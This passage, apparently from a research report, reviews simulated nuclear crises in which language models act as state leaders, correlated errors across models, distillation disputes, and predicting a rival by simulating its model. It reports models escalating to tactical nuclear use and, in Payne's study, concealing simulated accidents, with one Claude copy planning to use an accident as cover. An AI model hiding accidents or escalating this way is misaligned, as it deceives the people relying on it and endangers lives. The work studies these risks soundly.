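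Much of the escalation in such a game can depend on settings that any user could change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the conflict-free version with one small model from Mistral. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and the nations averaged 6.37. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average to 3.33. Keeping the temperature at 1 but asking each nation to write about ways to de-escalate before acting cut it to 2.76. Giving the nations a 50-word summary of research on escalation had little effect.

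Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version, and Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. But their result suggests that a few sentences from a staff officer may affect how strongly an advisor reacts to a rival.

Behavior also varies by model. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the design for 90 simulations with three models and recorded which targets they attacked. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Across the three models, the expected civilian harm per target rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. An advisor that looks restrained at the start of a crisis may therefore accept much more harm later.

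### Two leaders and thirty options

The most detailed study of two AI-run states in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne ran 21 games with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once, so each could see only what had happened on earlier turns.

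The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
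| 250 | Set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side chose an action at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a side could pass 450 without firing anything. Only 28 of the roughly 650 choices in the whole tournament were actions at 450 or above made before a game's last turn. Even so, nearly every game reached a level of violence that no crisis between real nuclear powers has reached.

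All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation's random accidents escalated the moves it had chosen.

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Payne suggests that training may make models unwilling to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

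The rules may also explain this behavior. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both players were told that backing down would make their allies defect. In another, each was told that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action." A real leader might receive equally alarming intelligence, but a game in which every player receives it can't show how often models would escalate in an ordinary crisis.

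### What a deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its highest action in a typical game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to about 900. Claude's highest action stayed near 850 with or without a deadline, but it won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one.

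In one simulated crisis, a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover" and that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without. Some included warnings of a first strike or the overthrow of the government, which could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

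The other models also failed to predict the change. On average, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the actions are unevenly spaced on the scale. An 85-point error could be the difference between a diplomatic protest and a full ground assault, but near the top it is less than one step. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponent would be, and Gemini tended to overestimate it.

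The largest forecasting errors could decide a game. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, which gained it enough territory to win. In another game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19, with one turn left, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes.

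Suppose A's leader announces that B's frigates must leave the shoal by Friday. A's advisor may have concluded from weeks of restraint by B that its threats are empty. But if B's advisor reacts to deadlines as GPT-5.2 did, that restraint is a poor guide to what it will recommend as the deadline nears. The developers of B's advisor might also be surprised if they had tested it only in crises without a deadline.

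### Accidents that nobody admitted

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. These accidents represented technical failures, misunderstood orders or unauthorized acts. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none explicitly did, and some planned to exploit the accident instead. After one accident, Claude wrote that its opponent might mistake the move for part of a deliberate strategy, which would provide cover for further nuclear posturing. Models generally attributed an opponent's accidental escalation to its intentions or character, as people often do.

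Silence made some sense in these games because looking dangerous could help a side gain territory, but it would make less sense for two states that both wanted to avoid war. If one of A's gun crews hit a frigate by mistake, A would probably want B to know at once that nobody had ordered it. The games give some reason to worry that an advisor wouldn't list this option. A's staff could guard against that by requiring a draft explanation to B after any accident.

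### Three models against their own copies

Payne's three self-play games bear most directly on whether advisors built from the same model would make a crisis safer:

| Both sides | Scenario | Payne's rating of each side's credibility | First nuclear-level move | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | A rising power challenges a declining one | High | Turn 4 | 7 |
| Gemini | A race for resources with a 15-turn deadline | Low | Turn 1 | 9 |
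| GPT-5.2 | A test of leadership watched by allies | High | Turn 6 | 40 |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory throughout but accepted this rather than take a larger risk. The Claude game was much more violent. On turn 5, one copy described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral but still chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. On turn 7, one copy threatened the other's cities while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. The difference between these threats decided the game in favor of the side that had been close to defeat two turns earlier.

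Payne uses the Claude game as evidence of a "credibility trap." Deterrence theorists often assume that if each side believes the other's threats, neither will test them. The Claude copies rated each other credible but escalated quickly, so Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it.

The other two games don't support this as a general pattern. GPT-5.2's copies were also highly credible to each other, and their game lasted as long as the rules allowed. Gemini's copies had little credibility, yet their game ended almost as early as Claude's. Payne argues that the effect depends on what opponents trust a side to do. They trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and Claude to carry out its threats. This is plausible, but if so, the models' willingness to escalate may alone explain the difference. A proper test would use one model in one scenario and vary only how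 well each side had kept its word in the past.

Each model played itself only once, and each in a different scenario, so these games can't establish how any model usually behaves against itself. GPT-5.2, for example, played itself without a deadline, and it became far more aggressive against other opponents when it had one. Payne also expected newer versions to replace these models soon, and those versions may behave differently.

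Comparing games within the alliance scenario is a little more informative because the situation stayed the same. Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 and finished in 19. GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself reached only 125 in 40 turns. These are only a few games, but they suggest that replacing one player can change the course of a crisis.

The arms-race model shows why copies of one AI model might produce both the calmest and the most violent games. Suppose a restrained AI model answers each unit of the rival's forces with 0.7 units and an aggressive one answers with 1.3. The loop gain is the product of the two sides' responses, and the arms race is stable when that product is below 1. Two restrained copies have a loop gain of 0.49, two aggressive copies have 1.69, and a mixed pair has 0.91, which is just stable. Whether using the same AI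 model on both sides makes a crisis safer or more dangerous therefore depends on how strongly that model reacts.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford used a much simpler game, which made it possible to repeat each version many times. In each period, models chose between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. If nobody attacked, it stopped after ten periods, but in most versions the models were told only that the number of periods was unknown.

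The prompt in Chupilkin's games ranked attacking alone as the best outcome, followed by peace, a mutual attack and being the only side attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a model had a reason to wait only if it valued the peaceful periods that might follow. In Schelling's example of surprise attack, by contrast, peace is the best outcome for both sides. The war rates in Chupilkin's games therefore can't show what models would do if neither side had anything to gain from war.

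Each of four models played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320. Copies of one model took all the seats in a game. The table gives the share of games that ended in war:

| Model | Baseline | Public messages | Three players | Known to last ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
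| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

All 80 games with a known end finished in war, including those between copies of Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline. Several models explained their attacks by reasoning backward from the last period. For example, suppose that each peaceful period is worth 3, attacking alone 5, a mutual attack 1 and being the only victim 0, and that these values add up over time. In period 10, there is no future peace to protect, so both sides attack and get 1. In period 9, if the other side waits, waiting is worth 3 + 1 = 4 and attacking is worth 5, so each side should attack in period 9 instead of waiting. The same argument applies to every earlier period.

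This argument depends on numbers that the prompt didn't provide. If attacking alone were worth 3.5, waiting in period 9 would be the better choice as long as the other side waited too, and peace could last until period 10. Either way, war would come by the end, so the 100 percent figure is not very surprising. It is more worrying that war began in the first period in 60 of the 80 games, although the ranking allowed nine periods of peace.

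Wars broke out in 52 of 80 baseline games and in 34 of 80 games where models could send public messages. Chupilkin attributes the difference to signaling and reciprocity, but it arose entirely in the first period, before either model could read the other's messages. There were 51 first-period wars in the baseline and 33 with messages. After that, one war broke out among the 29 remaining baseline games and one among the 47 remaining games with messages.

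What the models wrote to each other therefore can't explain most of the difference. Knowing that they could communicate, or having to write a public statement, may have made them less likely to attack. If advisors respond similarly, mentioning an open hotline in their instructions might help even before anyone uses it.

### Identical models, different choices

The baseline games also show how closely copies of a model match, because the two players' prompts differed mainly in whether they called the model Agent A or Agent B. Both copies attacked in 27 of the 80 games, neither did in 28, and only one did in 25. So in almost half of the 52 wars, one copy attacked while the other chose peace.

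Sonnet accounts for 20 of the 28 peaceful games. In the 60 games played by the other three models, a copy attacked about 66 percent of the time. If each copy had decided independently at that rate, there would have been about 26 games where both attacked, 27 where only one did and 7 where neither did. The actual numbers were 27, 25 and 8. Beyond the models' general tendency to attack, it seems that knowing one copy's decision would have helped very little in predicting the other's. This calculation combines three models, so it could hide a pattern within any one of them.

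These mismatches made war more common, since one attacker was enough to start it. Across all 80 games, copies attacked 49 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the games ended in war. If the copies had attacked just as often but always made the same choice, only 49 percent would have. In the game of Chicken at the shoal, however, a mismatch prevents a collision. States can't rely on copies of a model to match or to differ when it would help.

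### Where does the escalation come from?

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, blame the text that models learn from. They point out that classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing the threat. Officials often express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

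League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the escalation comes from the games. Their simulated crises turned nuclear only in the third version, when one side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, though the two states did carry out nuclear demonstrations in the first version. They carried out none in the second.

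League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in two ways. Their players began without assigned goals and could describe any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether players have an assigned goal and whether they have a menu. If goals cause escalation, players with an assigned goal should escalate with or without a menu. If menus cause it, players with a menu should escalate with or without a goal. If the model itself is the cause, it should escalate in all four combinations.

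*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that strategic writing in the training text simply taught models to think in threats. But peaceful explanations can accompany violent actions, as when GPT-5.2 described its campaign of nuclear strikes as "controlled."

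Later training probably matters too. Developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers, which tends to discourage harmful answers. According to Elbaum and Panter, the model that escalated most in Rivera's experiment was GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five without this training. Payne suspects that the same kind of training kept GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline made it look certain to lose if it held back, but outsiders can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

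Chupilkin's games provide the best evidence that escalation depends on both the model and the rules of the game. In the same baseline game, war broke out 95 percent of the time with GPT-5 and never with Sonnet. But when the models were told when the game would end, all four went to war every time, so the rules can override a model's tendencies. A government therefore can't certify an advisor as restrained without saying which goals, deadlines and instructions it used in the tests.

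### From simulated leaders to advisors

In all these games, a model's choice took effect immediately, as if a leader had approved every recommendation. Real leaders could filter or amplify the advice. Rivera and colleagues expected governments to use models as advisors before letting them act alone, but warned that leaders might come to carry out the advice with little thought. These results apply more to leaders who follow the advice that readily.

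Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models show how the models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. This limits the games' value for predicting a crisis run entirely by people. It matters less for studying AI advisors, because their behavior is part of what leaders will have to deal with.

League and Dawson's runs suggest that the question put to an advisor deserves as much attention as the choice of model. A's staff might ask how to keep the shoal, or how to end the standoff without losing a ship. Both questions seem reasonable, but if assigned goals drive escalation, the first could produce much more dangerous options. The country an advisor serves may also matter. In an informal test of a conventional strike, Fitoussi (2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*) found that one Claude model attacked China 10 times out of 12 when playing the United States, but never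 attacked the United States when playing China.

Payne's study comes closest to an advisor's work because its models had to assess the situation and forecast the rival's next move before choosing an action. In one game, Gemini warned in its assessment that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but it still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned it into an all-out attack. If staff had shortened Gemini's assessment to the forecast, their leader would not have seen the warning about a real strike.

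## How alike would rival states' AI advisors be?

In the simulated crises, copies of one model often played both sides, but states A and B would each choose and adapt their own advisor. How alike the two advisors were would depend partly on model lineage, meaning the base model, training data and teacher models used to make each one. Advisors with different names and owners can share much of their lineage.

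### Four routes to similarity

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and much of that text comes from the public internet. A's and B's developers would probably use the same encyclopedias, news archives and writings on nuclear strategy, so both models would learn many of the same facts and mistakes.

The two advisors would be more closely related if both states built them from the same open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download and alter them. The advisors would start as copies and differ only in what each state added or changed.

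Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). It can make rival states' advisors more alike even if the teacher's weights stay secret. B's developers could send a commercial model many thousands of questions, collect its written reasoning and train their own model to reason the same way. The student may pick up some of the teacher's errors along with its skills.

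Finally, models from companies with no contact could become more alike when they are later trained on people's preferences, if the companies reward similar ideas of a helpful and careful answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how this training affects copies of a single model. It used the correlation between the copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies always fail on the same questions. For one large model, preference training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 percent. The experiment doesn't show that the training also makes different companies' models more alike, an effect that would matter more to A and B if they had different suppliers.

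### Links between American and Chinese models

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers from institutions including China's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They trained the model further on specialized material to help gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the weights. The report concerned a research paper and did not establish that the Chinese military had put ChatBIT into service.

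Distillation leaves no copied file, so it is harder to trace. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in a joint 2026 advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness." They linked the campaigns to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models and to Alibaba's Qwen family.

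Beijing objected the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations and said that China "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Reuters reported in November that, during talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A commentary from a research center at Fudan University attributes the American campaign to deeper unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

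Much of this dispute is about legitimacy. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House accepts ordinary distillation but objects to covert, large-scale copying. The only parts of the dispute that affect how alike two advisors would be are whether the training happened and how much it shaped the student model. The American agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

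Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes how a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed the instructions that set models' stated identities. Qwen-Max's responses then identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. This is consistent with distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, but a model could also learn such answers from chatbot conversations posted online.

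All of this concerns the ancestry of commercial models, and it is uncertain whether governments' advisors share it. Chinese defense companies have won contracts for military tools that use DeepSeek, and The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. If these reports and the distillation claims are right, some military tools in the two countries may descend partly from the same model. But none of the reports identifies a model that advises Chinese or American leaders in a crisis, or describes what either government has added to one.

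### What would set the advisors apart

A's advisor would probably have A's intelligence reports, war plans and records of past crises, which B's developers could not use. A might fine-tune its advisor to treat any dispersal of launchers as a warning of attack, while under B's doctrine dispersal might be routine protection. The two advisors could then interpret the same six empty garages differently even if they started from the same weights.

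Different instructions and tools can also make rival states' advisors less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that comparisons of AI agents should cover the whole configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and interaction history. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, and the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing Llama with Qwen brought it to 0.40, so a few sentences of instruction reduced the correlation almost as much as adding a second model.

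A model's national origin may matter most on politically sensitive subjects. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examined how models describe peoples who live on both sides of a national border. One type of political error appeared in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Max but never in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen made it only nine times, so the evidence is thin. Still, two otherwise similar models might give their own governments' answers to a question such as who owns a disputed shoal.

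### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies it with a model of hiring. Each firm may do better by adopting the more accurate algorithm, whatever its competitors do. But if all the firms adopt it, they misjudge the same applicants, and together they may hire weaker applicants than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgment.

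Brittain-Hale and Soldaat apply the idea to military command, arguing that common AI systems reduce the diversity of thinking that officers need to recognize deception and surprise. Their argument concerns one side's staff. Between rivals, correlated errors can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on whether one frightened government is enough to start it or both must be frightened.

Researchers have measured such errors mainly with exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

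| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Shared developers and architectures explained only part of this agreement. In the HuggingFace set, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture by about 8, but two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time. In an extreme case from Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

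Pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different metric, CAPA, which adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

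Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, so they would agree 65.3 percent of the time. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full metric also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

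Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Error similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy, so rivals that each buy the best available model may get more similar errors than rivals that buy weaker models.

In a study by Begin and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between pairs drawn from Llama, Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and GLM. In the earlier example, each side's advisor has a 10 percent chance of misreading the exploding merchant ship. If A's advisor makes that mistake, the chance that B's does too is 10 percent with independent errors, 46 percent at a correlation of 0.40 and 71 percent at 0.68. This comparison is rough because the correlations come from small models answering questions about popular misconceptions, and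 they may not hold for models interpreting photographs of a burning ship.

Forecasting is closer to an advisor's work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website, all with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of an event. If crisis advisors did the same when asked whether a rival would attack, both sides would be too alarmed.

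The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how similarly the models reasoned. Spiro measured error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered close to 50 percent would miss by almost the same amount in the same direction every time. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. The models' shared tendency to say yes is better evidence of a common bias.

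Reading the advisors' briefs might not reveal whether the advisors would fail together. Tieman and Markou collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared each pair in two ways. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, and how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two answers together rather than separately, after allowing for how often each character appeared. If the patterns in one answer help to compress the other, the models probably produce text in similar ways.

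They then compared the pairs' mistakes on ten sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance, correlated failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text patterns to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The relationship with text patterns was modest, but it held in all ten sets. Two briefs that reach the same conclusion in similar words are therefore weak evidence that the models that wrote them have the same blind spots.

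*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic problem with these measurements, which is that two independent models will often fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess correlation in the data that Kim and colleagues had used shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan had both helped to establish the subject, Garg through the earlier study and Raghavan through the original theory of monoculture.

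But difficulty is hard to measure. Researchers usually infer that a question is hard because many models get it wrong, so they can mistake a blind spot shared by all the models for difficulty. In one test, OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues compared them only with one another, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right for the models they studied.

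Two advisors that misread the explosion would cause the same alarm in A and B whether the case was hard or the models were related, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the mistake came from the models' shared ancestry, one side could avoid it by changing suppliers. If nobody could have identified a mine from the available evidence, a new model would not help, and the states would need better sensors or to speak by telephone.

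### What would different models recommend in a nuclear crisis?

Most decisions in a crisis have no right answer, unlike exam questions. The largest comparison of models' advice on such decisions is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. Jensen and colleagues turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt five times to each of four American and four Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

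In each escalation scenario, a model recommended no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues call the last two the nuclear options:

| Model | Country of developer | No escalation | Nuclear options | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 46% | 10% | 47% | 17% |
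| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 58% | 13% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 36% | 15% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 40% | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 38% | 20% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 55% | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 32% | 23% | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | China | 45% | 16% | 37% | 27% |

Almost all the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

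The mix of answers differed significantly in 27 of the 28 pairs of models, and the differences did not follow country of origin. Chinese models had both the lowest and the highest rates of nuclear options. Models that were similar in one policy area could differ in another. DeepSeek and GLM were the closest pair on escalation but far apart on whether states should join arms-control agreements. Almost every answer on whether a state should build nuclear weapons was no, and none of the 28 pairs differed significantly on that question.

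A statistically significant difference can still be small. These tests also compare only each model's overall mix of answers. Two models with the same mix could recommend force in different crises, and models could agree in most crises despite having different mixes. The 27 pairs show that the models are not interchangeable, but not how often A's and B's advisors would recommend the same move in the same crisis.

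Models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs matched on 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. At least four of the five runs matched on 67 percent of prompts. On 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A and B could therefore ask the same model the same question, and only one of them might be advised to choose a nuclear option. Some of this variation comes from the temperature setting. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1.0, the level used in the nuclear benchmark, to 0.3 raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.54 to 0.85.

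Even a perfectly consistent model might advise two states differently. Across all eight models, nuclear options averaged 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 percent to Pakistan, 12 percent to China and 10 percent to the United States. In otherwise identical scenarios, nuclear options made up 55 percent of GLM's recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to Israel. If the United States and China both used DeepSeek, the rates would be 12.5 percent for the United States and 18.8 percent for China. The rates would be closer if the United States used Claude (8.2 percent) and China used ERNIE (6.4 percent).

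Some of these gaps may reflect the states' real strategies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the gaps bias. An advisor that ignored its own state's doctrine would not be very useful.

Models also responded differently to alarming prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on Claude, Gemini or Llama. If staffs on both sides wrote equally alarming prompts, some pairs of advisors would differ more in their rates of nuclear options.

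The benchmark's multiple-choice format can hide differences between models. Models could not propose private talks, consult allies or ask for more information, so two advisors that would have suggested very different compromises may have picked the same option. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most of the 40 alternatives that models proposed resembled a listed option, usually with conditions attached, but in a real crisis the two sides may be arguing about those conditions.

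Each question was also separate from the others, so no model had to respond to a rival's last move. All the prompts were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested.

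### Ancestry, errors and advice

Common ancestry, correlated errors and matching crisis advice do not always occur together. The Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes though they have no known common ancestry. Two copies of DeepSeek have the same ancestry but may give different advice about whether to threaten a nuclear strike. Advisors that make the same error can also give different advice, because good advice depends on what a state wants. If two advisors both mistake a mine for a missile, they may still recommend different responses because one state has more to lose from a war.

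In the standoff, correlated errors by the advisors could lead each side to blame the other for the explosion. If both advisors recommended holding firm, their advice could cause a collision even if neither had misread anything. Common ancestry between the advisors is at most a reason to suspect one of these problems.

Each fact also has to be tested separately. Developers' records could show whether the advisors share ancestry, and cases with known answers could show whether their errors are correlated. To learn how often their advice would match, someone would have to test both finished advisors on the same crises, with each advisor using its own state's documents and instructions. Neither A nor B is likely to give the other that access.

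## Could a state predict its rival by consulting a similar model?

B is unlikely to let A test its finished advisor, but if B built it from an open-weight model, A can download the same model. A could then describe the crisis as B probably sees it, ask the model what B should do, and treat the answer as a forecast of B's next move.

The CIA already has a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). That tool can only imitate a person, whereas software can be copied exactly. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one side can run the other's AI before dealing with it, assuming that the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do.

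A's forecast would be that good only if four conditions held:

- A has the same model and version as B.
- A can reconstruct B's instructions and secret information.
- The model gives stable answers.
- B's leader follows the advice.

### Finding the right model

Commercial models are hard to match because their providers can change them without notice. An open-weight model that B runs on its own computers is easier to match, since B may keep one version for years. But B has probably trained it further on its own records, in which case A can download only the original model and not the version B uses.

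B could also mislead A. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might supply fake code, or share the real code and then change it. For example, B could let A's spies find a contract for a model that B never uses.

If A has only a relative of B's model, asking it what B's advisor would say would probably work badly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences was better English. It compared their answers with the probabilities that the same models and others assigned to those sentences. A model's answers correlated slightly more with the probabilities of similar models than with those of less similar ones, but no correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

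Crisis advice is very different from grammar, and other research is more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so more accurately than other models trained to predict that same behavior. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects special access to their own workings or just that a model is most similar to itself. On either explanation, A would want the model most similar to B's advisor that it could find, and it would do better to give that model B's situation and see what it advises than to ask it about B's advisor.

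### Instructions, language and secrets

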